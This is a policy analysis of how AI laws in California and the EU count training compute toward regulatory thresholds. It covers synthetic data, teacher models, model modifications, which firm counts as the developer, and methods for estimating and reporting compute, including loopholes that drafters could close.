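The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds* has a larger allowance, under which developers would not need to track in detail any techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked. The study argues that estimates of compute vary by about that much anyway, and that thresholds work in factors of ten. But if the untracked operations dropped out of the total, a developer that had used 1.2 × 10^26 could report 9.7 × 10^25. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to within about 1% of an export threshold, so developers could probably take advantage of a 20% allowance. The study notes that DeepSeek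 spent about 20% of its compute budget for R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on post-training.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed that a developer's later training of its own model could create a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 operations. Developers would have had to work out which operations belonged to which model. The Commission's final guidelines avoid this problem by treating everything the original developer does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

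### Synthetic data

Because SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, the developer in the example would probably leave out the 1 × 10^25 operations its teacher model used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer later threw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed all 100 to find the ten.

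The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its synthetic data before training on it. Competitors could then use the data too, so few developers would publish their best data, but some might publish ordinary data to stay below a threshold.

The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds* would leave out most synthetic data. A developer can store it and use it for other models, so the study compares generating it to compiling any other dataset. It also argues that a company that generates its own data should not have a higher count than one that buys data. But the study acknowledges that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

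The study counts the compute used to generate training data when that data depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. The study counts both because the games reflected the program's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful to another program. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

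The distinction is sensible in principle but easy to exploit. A developer could have a frozen copy of its model write solutions in one large batch, store them, and train on them a month later. The stored data would look reusable, so the compute used to generate it would not be counted, though training on it might improve the model nearly as much as a continuous loop would.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's draft, opposes counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training mixture. A whole synthetic dataset rarely goes into the mixture, and the submission calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the part that does.

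The Commission's final rule answers much of the objection that compute used for synthetic data is hard to track. Discarded samples count too, so a developer does not have to trace which ones reached the training mixture. It needs a record of how much compute its data-generating jobs used, and it has to allocate chips to those jobs anyway. The objection is stronger for purchased data, since the seller may not reveal how many samples it rejected or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. The objection also partly holds when one dataset serves several models, because the Commission gives no rule for dividing the compute among them.

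Excluding synthetic data entirely would leave a large gap. According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for the model phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training it, though phi-4 is an extreme case. A drafter could meet most of industry's objection by counting only data generated by the developer, its affiliates or its contractors. The rule has to cover contractors, or the developer could pay someone else to generate the data.

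The drafter would also need a broader term than "data generation". The developer of Kimi K2, another recent model, used models to produce whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and improve data that people wrote. The Commission's general rule on compute that contributes to capability probably covers this work, but its specific rule on synthetic data refers only to generation.

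### Teacher models

Distillation uses compute to train the student, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce the outputs that the student learns from. In the example, these took 5 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25 operations respectively. Training the teacher used the most compute, but it doesn't count under any of the four sets of rules, and the Commission and the Joint Research Centre study both explicitly exclude it.

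The study counts the operations used to run a teacher model if the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. If the student learns only from finished text, the study's rule on reusable data applies and those operations do not count. The total for the same teacher and student could therefore depend on which kind of output the developer saved.

Pistillo and Villalobos described two ways to use distillation to stay below a threshold. A developer could distil from a model below the threshold and get a student as capable as a larger, covered model would have been. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. They thought the second plan would depend heavily on whether regulators checked for unreleased models. California's definition partly covers the second plan, because anyone who has trained a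 frontier model is a frontier developer, even if the model stays in-house. But the student would not be a frontier model, so duties tied to releasing one would probably not apply to it.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reusing an existing model can save up to ten times the compute. This is the least secure figure in their paper because it combines different kinds of comparison. One student model was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that ratio does not measure the compute saved relative to training an equally capable model from scratch. In the comparison that does measure this, the saving was 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Another estimate, of nearly tenfold, comes from a 2018 experiment with reinforcement-learning agents. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

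They proposed two corrections. A law could cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by the expected saving, lowering it to 10^25 for reused models in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The second correction would cover the student in the example by a wide margin. But in the United States it would also cover a developer that trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and a little help from a teacher, while leaving out one that used 9 × 10^25 without help.

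A third possibility is to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Oddly, the law would then cover the student in the example, whose total would be 14 × 10^25 operations, but not the teacher, which has 8 × 10^25 and may be the more capable of the two. If the developer used the same teacher for ten small students with 2.5 × 10^25 operations each, the law would cover all ten.

The first correction avoids this oddity, because the student is covered only if its teacher is. But it would not cover the example, or a chain in which each model teaches a slightly better successor and no single model crosses the threshold. A drafter worried about chains could add a criterion based on the student's measured ability. The clause on distilled models that New York dropped from its RAISE Act used cost instead.

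Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that the EU's act did not address model reuse. The Commission has since interpreted the act in developers' favour, and its guidelines leave the teacher model's training out of the total. They also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers partly credited their system's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier" that checks answers.

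### Discarded runs

The Commission, the Forum and the Joint Research Centre study all exclude discarded runs from the total. California's reference to "the original training run" suggests that it does too. A discarded run adds nothing to the final model's weights and improves the model only through what the engineers learned from it. Counting such runs would also penalize a developer for careful testing.

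Developers spend heavily on work beyond the final training run. Denain and Wu describe that run as only the last step in a long process of experiments, data generation and models that the company never releases. Discarded compute is therefore evidence of a company's resources, which a test of revenue or research spending can measure better than a compute count for one model.

The exemption applies only if the developer actually discards the run. If the developer starts training the final model from an abandoned run's weights, the Commission counts the compute that trained those weights. If the developer instead uses the abandoned model as a teacher to generate training data, the Commission counts only the compute used to generate the data. A developer that wanted to keep a large run out of the total would therefore prefer to use it as a teacher.

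With all five items in place, the running totals for the example are as follows.

| Items included | Total | Support for this total |
|---|---|---|
| Student's pre-training and reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^25 | SB 53, read narrowly; the Frontier Model Forum, which does not mention the next two items; *Training Compute Thresholds*, if the student learned from finished text |
| Adding synthetic data | 6 × 10^25 | The European Commission, if the data is not public; *Training Compute Thresholds*, if the teacher supplied probabilities |
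| Adding the teacher's training | 14 × 10^25 | None of the four texts; Epoch AI argues that distillation involves all three sources of compute |
| Adding discarded runs | 15.5 × 10^25 | None; three of the four exclude them |

The total passes California's 10^26 threshold only if it includes the teacher model's compute. The other four items come to 7.5 × 10^25, so arguments over synthetic data and discarded runs would not change the outcome in California. Every total is far above Europe's 10^25 threshold, so counting disputes in Europe would matter for much smaller models.

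### Merged and expanded models

Developers can also build a model from existing ones. They can merge models by averaging their weights, or use them as parts of a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model process each input.

Suppose a developer combines ten models in this second way, each trained with 10^25 operations. The European Commission adds up the compute behind all the weights, which comes to 10^26. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends taking only the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models tends to pool their existing abilities without creating new ones. The study acknowledges that a developer could hide operations this way, and suggests changing the rule if evidence of abuse appears. For merged weights, it instead recommends counting any shared base model once and then adding the compute unique to each version.

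The Commission's sum will overstate the ability of some combined models. It is still the safer choice for a rule that firms have reason to exploit, because a developer can contest the EU's presumption. California's law allows no such challenge, so a sum would have harsher effects there.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, separately trained parts form one model only if the developer then trains them together. A chatbot and a separate safety filter are therefore two models. The rule is reasonable for a filter, but it is unclear how it applies to two models whose weights a developer has simply averaged.

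Expansion adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved 20% to 76% of the compute. The 76% saving was for a small image model, and the same experiment saved 39% for BERT, a language model from 2018. None of the experiments they cite used a model trained with close to 10^26 operations, so the range is at most a rough guide to savings at that scale.

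One proposal would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations for models expanded from smaller ones, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. This conflates two problems. If a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^25 operations and expands it with another 6 × 10^25, a cumulative count already puts the model over the 10^26 threshold, and both California's wording and the Commission's support a cumulative count. If expansion lets a developer match a 10^26 model with only 5 × 10^25 operations in total, the method does save compute, as any better algorithm would. A special threshold for each efficient method would need constant revision and would give engineers a reason to avoid or rename the method. Lowering the general threshold would cover all such savings at once.

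### Safety work

Counting training that makes a model safer, such as teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, could discourage developers from doing it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines* warned that a cumulative count would lead developers to avoid minor safety modifications in order to stay under the threshold. It also noted that a small company could cross the threshold by slightly modifying someone else's model.

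Fine-tuning usually adds little compute. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% of its pre-training compute. Training a similar model on pairs of better and worse answers used about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the total. A developer planning a new model can allow for this by making its pre-training run slightly smaller. The incentive to avoid further training is more worrying after release. If a model's total is 9.98 × 10^25 and the developer then finds a dangerous flaw, the retraining needed to fix it could make the model subject to the law.

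An exemption for all safety training would be too broad, and the same study advises against one because safety and capability are hard to separate. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A developer could describe almost any reinforcement learning as safety work, and the regulator would have to judge the purpose of each run. A narrower allowance would avoid most of these problems. The law could disregard operations used to correct a flaw found after release, up to 1% of the total, if the developer reports both the flaw and the operations.

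Testing is easier to exempt because it does not change the model. The European Commission leaves out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If a developer then trains the model on the results, that training counts.

### Compute spent when the model is used

Running a trained model, called inference, also uses compute. A developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request could cut the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute could cut it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

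They proposed converting the extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request. If it uses 10^15 instead, they count it as a 10^26 model, because they treat the rise as a thousandfold increase equivalent to 100 times more training. The rise is actually ten thousandfold. They call the example purely illustrative and warn that the conversion rate could differ between tasks. The estimates also date from 2023 and 2024, when reasoning models had only just appeared.

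Even if inference compute could be converted accurately into training compute, it would fit badly into a training threshold. A developer knows roughly how much training it will do before it starts, but customers can decide later how long a model should think and how many answers to compare. The Joint Research Centre study leaves inference out for this reason, though it counts inference that forms part of training, as in AlphaGo Zero. Tools raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 model performed significantly better with access to tools, without additional training.

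Pistillo and Villalobos thought that developers might not shift much work to inference because it makes every request more expensive. This expense constrains a company serving millions of people much more than it constrains a single user with a dangerous question, who could pay for a thousand attempts and need only one to succeed.

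## Which model and which firm the threshold attaches to

The counting rules described so far add up operations for one model made by one developer. A developer can therefore lower its count, without hiding any operations, by dividing the work among several models or companies.

Suppose a developer plans to spend 1.4 × 10^26 operations on a chatbot, a coding assistant and a science assistant. It pre-trains one base model with 5 × 10^25 operations, copies it twice, and trains each of the three versions on its own subject with another 3 × 10^25. Each finished model has then used 8 × 10^25 operations. California's definition, which adds the compute for later modifications to that of the original run, probably treats the three as separate models below 10^26. Developers already build families of related models this way for commercial reasons, so the plan would not look unusual.

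The developer could also split the project between companies, with one pre-training the model and another finishing it. Or it could split the project into stages, releasing a model early and describing the remaining training as a modification of an existing product.

The European Commission partly addresses the first kind of division by treating the original developer's later training as work on the same model, even if a contractor does it. The three assistants would then appear to count as one model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, although the Commission's guidelines don't specify how to add up the compute used for parallel versions. A developer could avoid this by pre-training three models separately, but it would pay three times to teach them the same general knowledge.

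A definition based on single models also doesn't fit products that use many at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, includes systems as well as models in its definition of frontier AI for similar reasons. That works for an auditor, who can look at whatever the company runs, but less well for a compute threshold, because a system changes whenever its developer connects another model or tool.

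### The EU's one-third rule

The EU places its duties on a model's provider, the firm that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Many other firms then modify the model. Treating all of them as providers would make thousands of small companies document models they had barely changed, while treating none of them as providers would let a firm greatly improve a weak model without taking on any duties.

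The Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. It calls this an indicative criterion. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a firm below one third can't be certain that it won't count as a provider.

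Modifiers often don't know the original total, because developers keep it secret. A modifier that cannot reasonably find out or estimate the figure uses one of two fallback numbers:

- If the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission uses 10^23 as its rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose at all.

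A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for its modification, so it can add to the existing documentation instead of writing its own. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a ratio because running the same extra data through a larger model takes more operations, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model. But the ratio sets a high limit for firms that modify very large models. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a modifier can add almost 2 × 10^25 before it meets the criterion, about twice the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk for a model trained from scratch. A modifier that did not know the original total would have to stop at 3.3 × 10^24. Modifiers therefore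 gain from overestimating a secret total.

An earlier draft was stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, it set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^24 operations for modifying a model with systemic risk. For smaller original models, it made the modifier responsible if the compute used for the original and the modification together crossed the systemic-risk threshold. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* adds that this second rule applied only if the modifier knew the combined total or could reasonably be expected to know it.

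The final section on modifiers omits the second condition, which leaves a gap. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another firm adds 2.8 × 10^24. The total is 1.18 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. But the first firm never crossed the threshold, and the second is not presumptively a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. If the second firm had added 3.1 × 10^24, it would have become a provider and would have had to count the compute behind the weights it started from, which would have put its total over the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model as risky on its own initiative, but only after noticing it.

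### Modifications that each stay under one third

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, so one third is 10^25. A firm modifies it four times over a year, using 8 × 10^24 operations each time.

| Round | Share of the compute behind the model that the round starts from | Share of the original model's compute, all rounds added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 21% | 53% |
| 3 | 17% | 80% |
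| 4 | 15% | 107% |

By the end, the firm has used more compute on its modifications than the first developer used on the model. If each round counts separately, the firm never reaches one third, and each round makes the next one smaller relative to the compute already used. If the rounds are added together, the firm becomes a provider during the second round.

The guidelines do not settle which calculation is right. The criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and gives no rule for a series. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes this gap and advises firms to keep a running total anyway, because recital 111 counts compute cumulatively and the guidelines stress responsibility over a model's whole life. That is prudent, but a firm has a reasonable argument for counting each modification separately. The passage on a model's life concerns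 the original provider's own work, and the Commission adds that different considerations apply when another actor modifies the model.

A drafter could fix this with one sentence that adds together the compute of all modifications by the same firm and its affiliates and compares the total with the original model's. That would not cover a chain of unrelated firms. If five firms in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the last model will have used 3.7 times the original compute, though no firm has passed one third. The drafter could make each firm count everything added since the original, but the firm that happened to cross the threshold would then be responsible for compute that was mostly added by others. This is tolerable only if its duties are limited to its own modification, as they are in Europe.

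It is also unclear who is responsible for modifications below one third. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on modification into their licences. A developer that releases its weights openly is less able to do this, since it could lose the act's exemptions for open-source models if it imposes too many restrictions.

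### California's second threshold, and what replaced it

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a second, lower threshold for modified models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, and it treated whoever did the fine-tuning as the new model's developer.

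Below the second threshold, the bill classed the modified copy as a "covered model derivative" and left the original developer with a duty to take reasonable care that it did not cause catastrophic harm. This divided responsibility more clearly than Europe's rules do, but it put a heavy burden on developers that release weights openly, since they cannot control what others do with them.

However, the definition of a derivative had a gap. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the chip speed and rental price in this report's earlier training example, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, far more than nearly all fine-tuning uses. Read literally, the definition therefore meant that the most common kind of modified copy was neither a covered model nor, unless someone combined it with other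 software, a derivative. The drafters almost certainly meant such copies to count as derivatives.

SB 53 has no second threshold. It counts the compute used for later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When one company trains a model and another modifies it, the act can be read in two ways, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, illustrates with real companies. If compute is added up across both companies, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, for customer service. If it is not, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build AI products for programmers and lawyers, could offer near-frontier abilities by fine-tuning open models and stay outside the act.

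The definition of a frontier developer favours the second reading. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Airbnb would not have used the operations that trained Qwen. But the same wording creates a larger gap. If one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to a second, which adds another 6 × 10^25, the model's training has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations but neither company has used 10^26, so California could have a frontier model with no frontier developer. In Europe the second company would have added as much compute as the original training used and would plainly be the provider.

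Lawfare proposes counting compute cumulatively while narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. It suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change, but the department can only recommend it. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature replaced that power with an annual report from the department, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). The first report is due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

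### Who counts as the developer

SB 53 applies to a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Because starting a run is enough, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day, even if it abandons the run halfway. A developer that says it plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 is not covered until it goes past 10^26, so until a run crosses that threshold, coverage depends on how large the developer intended it to be.

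The phrase may also help with contractors. If a company pays a specialist firm to train a model, the specialist has trained it and the customer has arguably initiated the training. But it is debatable which of them "used" the computing power, particularly if both rented it from a cloud provider. The EU's rules are clearer, because a firm that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market is the provider. For a joint project, the provider is usually the coordinator of the consortium, though the Commission decides case by case. If a developer outside Europe clearly forbids use of its model in the EU, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead.

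California counts a developer's affiliates only toward the state's $500 million revenue test. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a common controller with it, even through intermediaries. Illinois also counts affiliates' revenue, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A large company therefore can't avoid either state's revenue test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

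Neither the frontier developer definition nor the compute count mentions affiliates, though. A parent company could have one subsidiary pre-train a model and another carry out the reinforcement learning, each using fewer than 10^26 operations. A court might well treat the two as one developer, but SB 1047 would have settled the point by defining a "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's definitions contain no equivalent, and adding those words would be the simplest improvement to them.

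Control is also narrower than influence. An investor that owns 30% of a laboratory, supplies its chips and sells its models may not control it, in which case the investor's revenue does not count.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer so that several legal entities in formal partnership can count as one. This stops partners from passing a half-trained model between them to keep each one's compute count low. It would not stop firms that cooperate without a formal agreement, and firms trying to avoid a threshold would have good reason not to sign one. A definition that covered firms "acting in concert" would be wider, but a regulator would have to prove the cooperation.

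### Releasing a base model and then building on it

Some counting rules exclude the compute used to make openly available resources, such as models and datasets. Casper and colleagues support this exemption, partly because records of how these resources were developed are often poor. They also argue that anyone can already use them for free, so a developer that starts from one contributes only the work it does afterward.

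The exemption gives a developer a reason to publish its own base model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, publishes the weights, and then uses 4 × 10^25 to turn it into a finished product. With the exemption, the developer's count is 4 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^26.

Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count an open resource if the developer itself released it recently, for example within the six months before work on the new model began. This would catch the developer in the example if it started the second stage immediately, but if it waited seven months, its count would fall back to 4 × 10^25. Developers would rarely find this worthwhile, because seven months is a long delay at the frontier and competitors could use the base model in the meantime. But a developer that publishes its base models anyway would get the lower count without giving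 up anything extra. It is also easy to dispute when work on a new model "began".

A stricter rule would count a developer's own earlier training, no matter how long ago it released the weights. Poor records would be no excuse, because the developer did the training itself. Neither SB 53 nor the Commission's guidelines exempt open weights, so both already seem to count this training. The loophole matters mainly for drafters who want to exempt open models, and they can limit the exemption to models that others made.

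### Regulating the company

Casper and colleagues say that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models, because closely related models are hard to tell apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers. Their sample definition covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

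A company-level test removes most of the problems described in this section. It would not matter whether the three assistants at the start were one model or three, because they would belong to the same company. Instead of filing a report for each new model, the company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report between those intervals whenever it made a decision likely to cause a large gain in capability. The duties could also cover risks that no single model creates, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

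Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in their processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation covers each product separately, which works because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so a legislature would have to revise the definition less often.

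Companies could also try to get around this test, most obviously by spreading research spending over several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Courts can disregard a sham company's separate existence, labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and banking regulators ask who controls whom. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be conspicuous. The reply is convincing for subsidiaries but weaker for independent partners, where a large company pays for a laboratory's research and licenses the results without controlling it.

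A company could also stay under a spending threshold without creating new entities. It could spend $950 million in each of two years and stay below a $1 billion annual threshold. The FRONTIER Act's July text makes this harder by measuring spending over 36 months. A company could also classify research as product engineering, and an auditor would struggle to separate the two in a firm with thousands of engineers doing both. A laboratory whose investor supplies chips below the market price will report less spending for the same operations. SB 1047 avoided that problem by valuing compute at average cloud prices, whatever the developer had paid.

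The choice of measure matters as much as the choice to regulate companies. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, recommends revenue on the grounds that compute and training-cost thresholds will fail to protect small developers. Revenue does protect them, but it is a poor guide to who is doing frontier research. Airbnb's revenue is far above California's $500 million threshold. A new laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing would fall below it, and would have only the lighter duties even if it trained the largest model in the world. A threshold based on research spending would classify both companies correctly.

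No company-level test will cover a small firm with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest developers would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they don't have a very good answer for the other developers. The efficiency gains that let Anthropic train leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations should eventually let smaller companies do the same.

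They also describe a compromise in which one model above a compute threshold triggers duties for the whole company. California's act is similar but narrower. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the act merely encourages developers to report serious incidents involving their other models. A company with one model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations and five at 9 × 10^25 has to report only on the first. If the duties covered all six, the company could avoid them only by keeping every model below the threshold, which would be much more expensive.

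## Measuring, reporting and checking the count

Even after a law defines which operations count and who they count toward, developers still have to estimate the total. The Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds* stresses that the standard methods give only an approximation. Near a threshold, the choice of method and inputs can decide whether the law applies.

### Two ways to estimate the total

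The hardware method works from the chips. The European Commission gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in operations, N the number of chips and L the length of the run in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Chips run well below their peak because they spend time moving data through memory or waiting for other calculations to finish. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

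The architecture method works from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights) that make up the model. D is the number of tokens, words or fragments of words, that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

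A developer could get either input wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, P covers only the parameters that are active for each token. D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer that entered the size of its dataset instead would understate the total by a factor of 164.

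The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* gets 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The gap is small, but the same proportional correction would raise an estimate of 9.5 × 10^25 to just over 10^26.

### A run near the line

A developer in California might train a model on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. The Commission uses 989 × 10^12 operations a second as the H100's peak speed. At that speed, the cluster would perform 2.56 × 10^26 operations in total. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%, which gives the following totals.

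| Utilisation | Estimated training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.51 × 10^26 | No |
| 35% | 0.90 × 10^26 | No |
| 42% | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10^26 | Yes |

The estimate crosses the threshold at 39%. A developer planning the run could defend either 35% or 42%, and its choice would decide whether California's act covered the model.

"Utilisation" can mean the share of time a chip is busy, which monitoring software often reports, or the chip's arithmetic speed as a percentage of its peak. A chip can be busy close to 100% of the time while performing arithmetic at 40% of its peak. The Commission's guidelines refer only to the average percentage of GPU utilisation, but their worked examples assume 50%, which fits the arithmetic measure.

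A chip's peak speed is typically about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and the figure of 989 × 10^12 operations a second is for 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the format. If the developer trained in 8-bit at 35% utilisation but entered the 16-bit speed, it would report 0.90 × 10^26 operations when the total was about 1.8 × 10^26. If a statute gives only a number of operations, developers can make this error by accident or on purpose.

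### Error margins and who bears the doubt

The European Commission lets a provider use any estimation method, as long as the provider's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. In the example, a report of 0.90 × 10^26 would be acceptable for any true total up to 1.17 × 10^26, so both the 35% and the 42% estimates fall within the tolerance.

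The Commission justifies the 30% margin partly by the difficulty of estimating compute before training ends. That is reasonable for a forecast, but the same margin applies after training, when the developer has records of what its chips did.

The guidelines also leave open what happens when the margin of error around the count includes the threshold. A provider that argues a model above the threshold is harmless must prove it, but that rule applies only once the count is no longer in dispute. Whether the model is above the threshold depends on the provider's own best judgement, so the provider gets the benefit of the doubt.

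A drafter could reverse this by counting a model at the top of its error margin unless the developer's records show a lower total. A developer with a 30% margin would then be covered once it reported 7.7 × 10^25 operations, while one with a 5% margin would be covered only from 9.5 × 10^25. This would give developers a reason to keep good records. The General Court similarly resolved the doubt against the firm in its Zalando ruling. The rule would cover some models whose true total was below 10^26, but their developers could avoid this by measuring more accurately. The rule would also need to require developers to use the chip's peak speed for the number format used and to measure utilisation as arithmetic achieved.

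The Joint Research Centre study recommends estimating compute both ways and taking the harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller figure than the ordinary average is. If the two estimates were 0.8 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26, the harmonic mean would be 0.99 × 10^26 and the ordinary average 1.05 × 10^26. A law that firms have reason to exploit should use the ordinary average or the higher estimate.

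### Itemised reports

Sometimes a developer cannot get an exact count. If it buys answers from another company's model, it will rarely know how many operations produced them. Casper and colleagues would let developers make reasonable estimates in such cases, for example from the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. They suggest that regulators publish approved methods, acceptable error margins and templates.

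To stop developers abusing this freedom, they would also require an itemised report that an auditor can check. Each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing would have its own entry, which would:

- describe the activity and its purpose;
- explain any reliance on open resources, and any claim that the activity only reduced risk;
- justify the estimates;
- show the calculation and the resulting cost and compute.

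An itemised report makes evasion easier to prove. A developer that reports only a total can leave out several weeks of reinforcement learning and blame the shortfall on its assumptions about utilisation. If it has to list its activities, it would have to leave out an entry that its engineers know should be there.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports add to developers' work and give regulators sensitive information. Chip-by-chip logs would also be unwieldy, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, because developers can't measure utilisation separately for several jobs running on the same chip, and some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes. Averages for the whole cluster would be acceptable, according to the same paper. Entries for each phase of training, backed by these averages, would be a workable compromise.

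### When the duty to report begins

The EU's AI Act is a more useful template for reporting than California's transparency report, which does not have to state training compute. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". That phrase leaves open how certain the provider must be that the model will meet the threshold.

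The European Commission reads the notification duty broadly, so a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. Because developers allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission and give the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, including after release.

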